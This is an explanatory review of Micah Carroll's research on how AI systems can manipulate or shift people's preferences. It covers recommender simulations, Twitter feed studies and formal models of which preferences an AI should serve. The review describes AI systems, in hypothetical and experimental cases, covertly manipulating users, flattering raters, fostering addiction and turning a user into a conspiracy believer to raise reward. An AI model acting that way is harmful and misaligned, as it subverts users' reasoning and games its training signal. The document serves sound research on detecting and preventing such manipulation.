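# Micah Carroll's research on AI manipulation and influenceable human preferences

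## Carroll's question and what counts as manipulation

AI systems built to do what people want may also be able to change what people want. Micah Carroll, an AI safety researcher, studies this problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces it through a user named Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard this and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot honour both requests, and it is not obvious which should take priority. Alice made the first request in anticipation of the second, but a refusal would affect her now, when she wants the fast food.

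In a second version of the example, developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns during training that soothing her worries about health leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, and she stops worrying, eats what she likes and ends up truly satisfied. The final Alice endorses what the assistant did, though the initial Alice might have found it horrifying. Unlike in the first version, where Alice simply changed her mind, the assistant helped to change it and was rewarded in training for doing so. Her final approval is therefore weak evidence that the assistant served her, because successful influence of this kind would produce approval whether or not it did.

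Carroll earned a statistics degree at UC Berkeley in 2019, was a research intern at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and began a PhD there under Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, according to Wonderfest's 2022 profile, *Micah Carroll*. The three studied recommender systems with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and Carroll later worked on language models with scholars of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS's undated mentor page, *Micah Carroll*, lists Carroll as a member of OpenAI's safety team, on leave from the PhD. Carroll was still publishing at OpenAI in June 2026, when Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) came out, and now works on deception and monitorability. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a model's behaviour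 from, for example, its written reasoning.

### How training can reward influence

In reinforcement learning (RL), developers train a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function scores each outcome; in Carroll's work, it represents how a person evaluates what the AI does. Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose its next action. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts in training, and a system trained on only the next step's reward is called myopic.

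Carroll's work applies these ideas mainly to recommender systems and chatbots. A recommender system selects the posts or videos a user sees next, and its reward is usually engagement, such as clicks or watch time. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and further training pushes the model towards answers people rate highly.

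Neither setup instructs the system to change anybody, but Carroll and colleagues report Russell's 2019 argument that influence can arise anyway. A system rewarded for people's future satisfaction can earn the same extra reward by giving them what they want or by making them easier to satisfy. Carroll's work is largely about the second route. A training setup creates an influence incentive when changing the person raises the system's reward. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, from any cause, including ordinary growing up.

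### Four axes of manipulation

Not every such influence counts as manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger try to work out which kinds do. They set aside propagandists who use AI as a tool and ask when a system manipulates people without its designers intending it. They describe four axes on which definitions of manipulation differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not offer a single definition for machines, and philosophers do not agree on one even for manipulation between humans.

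Informally, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. The paper identifies incentives using causal influence diagrams, which Tom Everitt and others developed. These have nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about its environment and its rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. For example, a recommender observes the user's state s₁ at step 1 and chooses a post a₁, which earns a reward r₁. The post also affects the user's next state, s₂, which affects the next reward, r₂. One path in the diagram is a₁ → s₂ → r₂, from the system's action, through the user, to the system's reward. This path is an influence incentive if training counts the sum of the rewards. If training counts only r₁, the incentive to change s₂ disappears, because r₂ is no longer counted.

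Myopic systems can still cause harm. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that one-step rewards already favour clickbait and angry posts, which get immediate engagement. A longer horizon allows slower strategies, such as making a user addicted, which no recommender can do in a single step. Designers can try to remove the incentive to influence users by restricting what the system can do to people or by penalising influence heavily. They can also hide the incentive from the system by training it on a deliberately false causal model in which its outputs do not affect the user.

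Drawing the diagram is difficult because it needs separate nodes for a person's beliefs and preferences, and the boundary between them is unclear. The system's internal representation of the world may not contain that boundary at all. Looking only at the reward rule can also mislead, because a language model that learns to predict text from novels and the internet can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitation. An analyst therefore has to look at the training data as well.

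An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never act on the incentive, because there is too little data, the model is too weak, or training settles on a different policy that scores well enough. And a network with random weights could in principle behave in a maximally manipulative way, though the probability is extremely low. In practice, Carroll and his coauthors expect incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn, so changing them is worthwhile whatever the definition of manipulation turns out to require.

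The intent axis separates systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that stumble into the behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* says a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about machine minds, and the paper holds that designers remain responsible. One proposed measure comes from Ashton's earlier work, which borrows from criminal law. Under this measure, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, foresees that its action will cause the result, can observe the result when it occurs, and benefits from it. Zachary Kenton and others suggest changing how the system's actions affect the world and testing whether its policy adapts.

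Ashton's condition of foresight is hard to check, because a language model's representation of the world is implicit in its weights and researchers have no agreed way to extract it. They have no agreed threshold for intent either. But a definition without intent would count some accidents as manipulation. For example, a system in training tries actions at random, and one of them may happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded.

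Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is hard to measure by asking people, because they may be mistaken about how the system works, as its own engineers sometimes are, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system in general. It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of for the influence to count as covert: that an algorithm is at work, how it makes decisions, or how its developers trained it.

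There is now some experimental evidence that awareness matters. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an interface identified the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective. The interface also described potential harms, so the figure combines the effect of knowing about the influence with the effect of a warning against it.

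Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the person is aware of the influence. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they do not. Deception, which aims to create a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, is a special case of manipulation, because people can also be manipulated without being given false beliefs. Manipulation does not require lying either. For example, true reports of recent plane crashes may keep someone off a flight.

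Carroll and his co-authors find harm the least settled of their axes. They cite a definition by Jonathan Richens and others, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. Measuring harm this way requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. The person's initial state is a poor baseline because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. Carroll's 2022 work instead estimates natural shifts, the changes that would have happened without the system. Even a perfect estimate would leave a value judgement, because someone might have become more polarised even without a recommender, and it is not clear that this outcome is a good standard for judging harm.

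Some researchers have proposed avoiding such judgements by calling all intentional influence manipulative, whether or not it is harmful. Carroll and his co-authors object with the example of a reinforcement learning system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. The system has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. The students may well have asked for this. A definition that counts such teaching as manipulation is too broad, so it also needs to consider harm, or at least consent.

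### One case on all four axes

The paper mentions a recommender that earns reward for engagement and draws viewers into a long video series. The viewers are no longer much interested, but they keep watching because of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because one has already put time into it.

The recommender has an incentive to influence the viewer's state because the first episodes add hours that she does not want to have wasted, which leads her to watch more later. A myopic system would not have this incentive, because it ignores later watch time. To test for intent, one could retrain the recommender on simulated viewers who feel no sunk cost and quit as soon as they are bored. If it stops favouring long series, the original policy depended on the bias, but if it still recommends them, the series may simply have been popular. The influence is likely to be partly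 covert, since the viewer knows that a recommender chose the video but probably does not know that her reluctance to waste earlier hours is part of why that choice increases watch time.

The difficulty in this case is establishing harm, which requires knowing what she would otherwise have done with those evenings and whether it would have been better for her. The authors suggest asking users about their meta-preferences, meaning what they want their own habits and wants to be. A platform could ask people in advance how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. The advance question works fairly well here, but the later one runs into Alice's problem, because a viewer thirty hours into a series has a motive to call those hours well spent. Platforms also have a direct conflict of interest when users would honestly answer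 "less".

### Later definitions

Whether the video recommender manipulates therefore depends on which axes a definition requires. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act prohibited "purposefully manipulative" techniques without defining them. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed a definition that requires three of the axes: incentives, intent and covertness. They also asked lawmakers to protect preferences as well as behaviour, because a system that distorts what people want today may not affect what they do until much later.

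Franklin and colleagues pointed out that manipulation need not be covert, since a person can know that someone is guilt-tripping them and still be manipulated. Under the 2023 paper's rule, a guilt trip that the victim notices and resents would be coercion. But the paper also describes coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable choice, which a guilt trip does not do. The proposal keeps covertness as a good but fallible proxy. It adopts Ashton's four conditions for intent, which are difficult to apply because it is hard to establish what a system foresees.

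*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias. It treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, whereas the 2023 paper contrasts the two. The newer definition handles the guilt trip better, since awareness is no longer the test. The paper also distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the subversion of someone's reasoning, which manipulation always involves. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person. Akbulut and colleagues summarise Article 5 of the EU AI Act as focusing mainly on outcomes and requiring significant harm, actual or likely.

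The researchers used this division in nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their belief on a question of public policy, finance or health, discussed it with a language model, and rated it again. They then faced decisions that included committing money. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics. They gave another a covert goal without that instruction, and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards with similarly one-sided information. The tested model could manipulate when prompted to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), reports that it was least effective on health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much participants' beliefs or behaviour changed.

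So process and outcome need separate measurements. This finding is an advance on 2023, but it does not settle the older difficulties. The measure of success counts every change of mind, including those due to good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". The experimenters also supplied the covert goal in both versions of the model, so the studies show what a model can do with such a goal, but not whether ordinary training would produce one, which was the 2023 paper's question. Finally, outcome harm depends on a person's self-interest. If the influence has changed what the person wants, as it did with Alice, someone still has to decide whether the earlier or the later preferences define that interest.

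## Recommender systems: a simulation and a test on Twitter

A recommender trained for engagement could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, as long as the user kept clicking. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that anyone who chooses a recommender is also choosing how it will affect its users' preferences, and should examine those effects before deploying it. They propose estimating the preference shifts that a new policy would cause, judging whether those shifts are unwanted, and penalising the unwanted ones in training.

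### Estimating shifts before deployment

A platform cannot observe preferences. It has records of slates, meaning the lists of items it showed, and of what each user clicked. To get from clicks to preferences, the method assumes a rule for how people choose. It represents a user's preferences at step t as a vector uₜ and each item as a vector x, and the engagement value of the item is their dot product, x·uₜ, which is highest when the two point the same way. The probability that the user picks item x from slate sₜ is then

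P(x | sₜ, uₜ) ∝ P(sₜ = x) · exp(β x·uₜ)

The first factor is how common that kind of item is in the slate. The number β sets how predictably the user follows their taste. A user is about 55 times as likely to pick a perfectly matching item as an equally common one with an engagement value of zero if β is 4, but only about 2.7 times as likely if β is 1.

The researchers train a neural network on histories of slates and clicks. Given a user's history so far, the network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule converts this distribution into a predicted click, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the actual clicks. The training data don't include users' true preferences, but the clicks are evidence about them because only some preferences would make those clicks likely.

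To forecast the effect of a new policy, the network estimates a user's preferences, the policy produces a slate, and the simulation draws a click and adds it to the history. Repeating this over many steps and runs gives the expected preferences under a policy that nobody has deployed. The old recommender has already influenced existing users, so a second version of the method infers a user's initial preferences from later clicks and simulates how they would have developed under a different policy.

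The method depends heavily on the choice rule. Carroll and colleagues think inferring preferences without some such assumption would be too difficult. When they gave the method a moderately wrong rule, its estimates remained close to the best achievable, but larger errors in the rule made them worse. Wrong rules also predicted clicks less accurately, so a platform could test a rule against its click data. This test is incomplete because different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply exactly the same clicks.

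### Judging and penalising them

Carroll and colleagues name "safe" preference shifts and flag whatever departs far from them, without trying to define a good shift. One safe shift, which they call very crude, is no change at all, so the user's initial preferences remain the standard. The other is the natural shift, which would ideally be how preferences develop in someone who could attend to all the available content and had full control over how their preferences changed. No such person exists, so the researchers use the preferences a user would develop under random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's own selection.

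The method takes the items that a user chose under policy π and scores them three times: by the user's current preferences, by their initial preferences u₀, and by their natural preferences uₜʳⁿᵈ. If a recommender has changed someone a lot, the items they now choose will tend to score badly by the other two standards. The penalised objective, summed over all steps, is

E[ r̂ₜ(uₜ, π) + ν₁ r̂ₜ(u₀, π) + ν₂ r̂ₜ(uₜʳⁿᵈ, π) ]

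where r̂ₜ is the engagement value of the chosen item under the preferences in brackets, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The added terms look like bonuses, but they come from subtracting a penalty, namely the gap between how well the items suit the user as they now are and how well they would have suited the unchanged or naturally changed user. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

### What happened in simulation

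Testing the method requires knowing users' true preferences, so the researchers simulated users. The simulation represents preferences and content items as directions on a circle, with the items spread evenly around it. Users' preferences start near 130°. Their choices are more predictable when their preferences are near 80°, where β is 1, and even more predictable near 270°, where β is 4, so a recommender can get the most engagement from users whose preferences are near 270°.

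The users' preferences change according to a rule adapted from economics work by Bernheim and others, in which people gradually shift towards preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. The users also expect future feeds to resemble whatever is most common in the current one. A recommender can therefore shift their preferences towards one kind of item by filling the feed with it, so that they expect a preference for it to be easier to satisfy.

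The data consisted of 10,000 interaction histories of length 10, generated by a mixture of policies. About half came from a policy that showed the random slate 80% of the time. These histories help the network estimate natural shifts, but a real platform may not have much data like this.

Under random recommendations, the users stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°. The unpenalised RL recommender concentrated them around the opposite point, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. The table gives the average scores Carroll and colleagues report over 1,000 runs. They used the true user dynamics here for both training and evaluation, to test the scores separately from errors in the learned user model.

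| Chosen items scored by | Myopic | RL | Penalised myopic | Penalised RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised RL has the highest engagement and the lowest sum. Its negative score on natural preferences means that its users ended up choosing items that, on balance, they would have disliked if the system had not influenced their preferences. This system was not trained on the two safe-shift scores, so its column is the clearest evidence in the table that a longer horizon can increase engagement by changing users.

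Carroll and colleagues call the penalised RL system's loss of engagement slight, but its engagement of 5.28 is about 30% below the 7.49 of unpenalised RL. It is about 8% below that of the myopic system, which is the fairer comparison for a platform that does not yet use RL. With equal weights, the penalised system was trained to maximise exactly the sum in the bottom row. Its sum of 16.05 therefore shows that the training worked and that avoiding the shift is possible in this environment, but it is not independent evidence that users are better off.

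A real platform would not know the true dynamics and would have to rely on the learned user model. When the researchers used that model for evaluation, it still ranked penalised RL above unpenalised RL, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's safety, with an estimated sum of 8.91 against a true 6.33. When they also trained the recommenders inside the learned model, the unpenalised one scored an estimated 7.17 against a true 3.36. The estimates for the safer, penalised systems were much closer to the truth and slightly too low. A designer who only wants to know which of two policies is safer might still get the right answer, but one who sets a minimum score for deployment could approve a policy that should have failed.

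Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is idealised. Real people's preferences depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect in their feeds, and learning such dynamics may take far more data, and more varied data. The researchers also designed the environment so that an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate, but manipulation won't be worthwhile in every real setting. They define a preference as whatever explains the next click, which leaves out what a person wants in the long run.

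### Is "natural" the right standard?

Choosing random recommendations as the standard is itself a value judgement. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but say "the execution is lacking", because people welcome some of the changes that a recommender causes. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. A recommender that caused this change would score worse on both of the 2022 standards, even though the user wanted it. Ashton and Franklin propose asking people for consent before showing them content likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers. They concede that a recommender might then start changing what people consent to.

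The 2022 paper already replies that the safe region is deliberately conservative. Its list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless policies, and a flagged shift is a reason to investigate further. This is a reasonable answer to the mushroom case, but a weaker one to the opposite error, where a natural shift is itself bad. The simulated users drift towards 80° under random recommendations because preferences there are easier to satisfy, and the model does not show that this makes them better off. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 theory also shows that an objective based on natural shifts can still reward influence.

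A designer could instead try to remove the incentive to manipulate preferences, leaving less to penalise. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train a system so that it cannot use changes in the user to gain reward. This removed the incentive in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, but the experiment also showed that removing it does not guarantee safety in an unstable environment. Similarly, the myopic recommender in Carroll's 2022 simulation shifted its users' preferences even though it gained nothing from later steps.

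### What Twitter's algorithm showed people

The simulation doesn't establish what happens on a real platform. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of whether ranking by engagement shows real users what they say they want to see. Twitter's algorithm at the time scored tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering, so it was closer to the simulation's myopic recommender than to its RL one.

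In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users through a crowd-working site. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Comparing the two sets controls for whom people choose to follow, and asking people what they want to see separates that from what they click on.

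Milli and colleagues report effects in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings in the chronological feed. The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (0.47 SD, or 0.75 SD among political tweets alone), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). After reading them, people felt angrier (0.27 SD), worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). They also reported more happiness, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had predicted more happiness but less anger, sadness and anxiety, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back.

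Overall, people wanted to see the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted to see its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increases time spent on the platform, so engagement and stated preferences differ at least on politics. The complaint that engagement ranking ignores what people want is much weaker for other tweets.

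*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a later study of the same platform under its new name, also found that the algorithm amplifies engaging content that conflicts with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats may reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm may learn from these replies to show them more such posts. The researchers have not yet tested this mechanism causally.

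Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and the reduction in hostility came mostly from dropping tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common. This analysis was exploratory, and with only twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side to promote.

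Stated preferences are also scarce, because users answer surveys or press "show less" far less often than they click. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets users type what they want, including things they would like to become interested in. A language model scores how well items fit a large set of simulated requests, smaller models learn to predict those scores with less computation, and the recommender adds the predicted fit to its usual engagement score. In a test with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people rated their control over recommendations at 5.4 out of 7, against 4.4 with ordinary filters, and their satisfaction at 5.7 against 4.9. The share of films they marked as interesting did not change significantly. Each person spent eight minutes with each version, so the study cannot show whether months of recommendations would change what people request.

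### Lasting change

The Twitter study has the same limit. It measures what the algorithm shows people and how they react to each tweet at one point in time. Feelings reported right after reading a tweet are not preference shifts in the 2022 paper's sense, and Milli and colleagues warn that the changes in how people felt about their opponents may not persist.

A field experiment provides better evidence on this. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made attitudes towards policy and current political news 0.12 SD more conservative. Switching it off for people already using it had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected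 party identification or hostility between the parties. The result for switching on comes from about 1,200 people, since most participants were already using the algorithm.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by whom people follow. Users exposed to the algorithm began following conservative activist accounts, and kept following them after it was switched off. The algorithm did influence what people think, but the experiment did not test whether the new attitudes made users engage more, so it is not evidence that the algorithm had an influence incentive. The lasting change in whom people follow also complicates the baseline in the earlier Twitter study, because a chronological feed consists of posts from accounts that the algorithm may have led people to follow. For the same reason, a platform could not find out how its users would have developed naturally just by switching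 its recommender off.

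## Formal analysis: which preferences to serve when AI can change them

A designer who knew how a user would have developed naturally, and how every possible action would change that user, would still have to decide which of the user's successive preferences to serve. In the 2024 paper that introduced Alice, Carroll and colleagues isolate this decision by assuming the designer knows all of this. They compare eight ways to decide, each of which either can reward influence that the person may object to or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

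### A model of changing preferences

The standard mathematical model of RL is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds a set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state covers anything in the person that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The full model is

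M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of external states, Θ the set of cognitive states and A the set of actions. T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the joint probability of the next external and cognitive states, so an action can change the person as well as the world. R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. In practice, it is the reward function a researcher would get by using the best available technique for learning someone's evaluations on that person now. Such techniques can't fully separate preferences from moods, biases and false beliefs, so the model uses the broader term "cognitive state".

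In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), the same event can have several scores, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The designer then has to choose an objective, a rule for scoring whole histories, and that choice determines which cognitive states' evaluations count.

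Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states the person passes through, compared with an AI that does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person. This definition is broader than the one based on causal diagrams because it includes side effects. For example, an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change people.

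### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is Bob, who is either in his natural state or in an influenced state, in which he believes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural one. In his natural state, Bob scores inaction at +10 and conspiracy content at −100. In his influenced state, he scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy content at +100. In either state, he wants the AI to follow his current preference even if his state later changes. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

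Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's cognitive state at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Over H steps, the totals are

- constant influence: −100 + 100(H − 1)
- inaction: 10H

Inaction scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influence scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. A system trained on this objective would therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he initially objects.

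Final reward scores every step by the person's cognitive state at the end, because people often judge better in hindsight. In Bob's case, this makes influence the best policy even over a single step. Showing Bob the content once converts him, and converted Bob scores that action at +100, while natural Bob scores inaction at +10.

Initial reward, which scores everything by the cognitive state at the start, does not lead the system to convert natural Bob. But if the designer learns Bob's reward function after he has become a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his natural state, the best policy would convert him again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because the converted Bob will still want conspiracy theories.

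*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds a related mechanism into a simulation. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values, which can become outdated if the assistant updates it slowly. Relying on the assistant pulls the user's values towards that model. This pull is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding about real assistants.

### Eight objectives

| Objective | Idea | Main failure |
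|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Score each step by the person's cognitive state at that step | Rewards moving people into states in which they give higher scores |
| Final reward | Score every step by the person's state at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so any influence that wins final approval pays |
| Initial reward | Score every step by the person's state at the start | Can lock people in, or leave them unhappy in pursuit of an old goal |
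| Natural-shift reward | Score each step by the states the person would have been in if the AI had done nothing | Can still reward influence, and doesn't help people improve on their natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Use real-time reward, but allow only policies that leave natural development unchanged | May leave little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Count only the next step, scored by the person's current state | Influence that pays off at once remains, and the system is less capable |
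| Privileged reward | Score every step by one cognitive state that the designer considers correct | The designer has to identify that state, and serving it can still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Allow only policies that every possible self rates at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

Carroll and colleagues show that optimizing initial reward can still lead an AI system to change a person's preferences, even though the change can't affect the scoring. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to do so, but he would then find that he hated being a poet. Derek initially scores a poet's life highly, so the best policy under initial reward is to push him into it and keep him there, even though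 he would score every step at −10 once he was living it. In other examples of this kind, the later dissatisfaction can be arbitrarily large.

Natural-shift reward fails Derek for the same reason. If the AI did nothing, he would remain ambitious and idle, so his natural preferences match his initial ones. The 2022 penalty for recommender systems also relies partly on natural shifts. In these two examples, real-time reward makes the opposite mistakes to initial reward. An AI maximizing it leaves Derek alone but converts Bob.

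ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy's expected total to be at least as high as inaction's when evaluated from every cognitive state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. ParetoUD can therefore recommend influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

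This condition generalises a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which requires people to agree both before and after a nudge that it was beneficial. Approval afterwards, as in Alice's case, is not enough. The drawback is that a single dissenting self can block a policy. ParetoUD recommends inaction in four of the paper's five main examples. In the fifth, a man drinks less water than he wants to, and ParetoUD recommends making him more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, and it suggests that agreement among selves is not enough to establish whether the means are acceptable.

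### Which objectives existing systems resemble

Carroll and colleagues liken RL recommenders to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. They liken RLHF to different objectives depending on what counts as a step. If each word or word fragment is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because a rater judges the answer after reading all of it. An answer can then score well by winning the rater over as they read, for instance by flattering them, sounding authoritative or withholding information. If each whole answer is one step, RLHF resembles myopic reward.

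Developers of a therapy chatbot would be using initial reward if they learned what a user wants now and then trained the chatbot to satisfy those wants over long simulated conversations. The chatbot may then encourage any unhealthy patterns of thought the user currently endorses, even if the user would later have come to question them.

These comparisons depend on idealised assumptions, including that a person's cognitive state can be inferred from the record of an interaction and that different people change in the same way. Real training data mix judgements from many people at different moments. Carroll and colleagues think this arbitrary mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance between a person's selves, which is plausible. The comparisons are interpretations of training methods and do not measure how deployed systems affect people.

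### How the horizon affects influence

Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether a short optimization horizon prevents influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing three effects of a longer horizon. It makes slower kinds of influence possible, such as addiction. It also gives the system more time to make up the reward it loses by influencing someone. In Bob's case, influence is possible in one step but yields a net gain under real-time reward only from the third. But a longer horizon can also include later losses from influence that a shorter one leaves out.

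The paper's first theorem extends the reasoning about Bob to a class of simple settings with finitely many states and two reward functions, where each action's outcome is certain and the person can't change back. If the long-run average reward per step after influencing the person is higher than the best the system could achieve without influencing them, then every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence them, provided the horizon is long enough. Any reward the system gives up to change the person is lost only once, while the gain accumulates with every later step. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. It also doesn't show that the influence is bad, since a tutor whose pupils permanently come to enjoy mathematics could meet the same condition.

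The paper's example of the third effect is clickbait, which scores higher than honest news at first but lowers later scores by leaving the user disillusioned. A system that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait for a user who is not yet disillusioned, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait could also be long enough for the system to raise its total score by addicting users.

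The relationship between horizon length and the incentive to influence can also reverse more than once. In one constructed case, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile from two to five, the best policy from six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen onwards. Therefore, no general rule to use short or long horizons can remove influence incentives.

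A system's horizon can even be hard to identify. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but it chose each for its predicted effect on watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a platform repeatedly retrains such a system on the data it generates, and the system's predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up with the same policy as long-horizon RL. Real platforms may not meet these conditions.

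### Objections and limits

Instead of using a DR-MDP, a designer could include the person's preferences in the state and use one reward function that depends on them, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the designer would still have to choose which preferences to serve. When the AI first shows Bob conspiracy content, the state before the step contains natural Bob and the state after it contains influenced Bob, so the designer has to decide whether to score the step at −100, at +100 or by some combination. Using the state before the step amounts to choosing real-time reward. They also prove that a designer who has already chosen an objective can always rewrite a DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP by storing the whole history in the state, but this doesn't help the designer choose the objective.

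A more serious objection is that real-time reward is correct. If Bob's scores are accurate, he gains more from his new life than he lost in the conversion, so perhaps the AI should convert him. This argument assumes that scores can be added up over time and that +100 from one self means the same as +100 from another. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Perhaps natural Bob's objection should instead grow with the number of steps at stake, so that it always outweighs the later gains. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two would keep raising their scores against each other without end.

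Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which the selves agree:

| Cognitive state | Score for inaction | Score for influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced | 25 | 20 |

Both selves prefer inaction to influence by five points, but the influenced self scores every action 20 points higher. A system maximising real-time reward therefore chooses influence at every step except the last. Over three steps, this earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for inaction throughout. The system acts against both selves' wishes in order to keep the person in the higher-scoring state.

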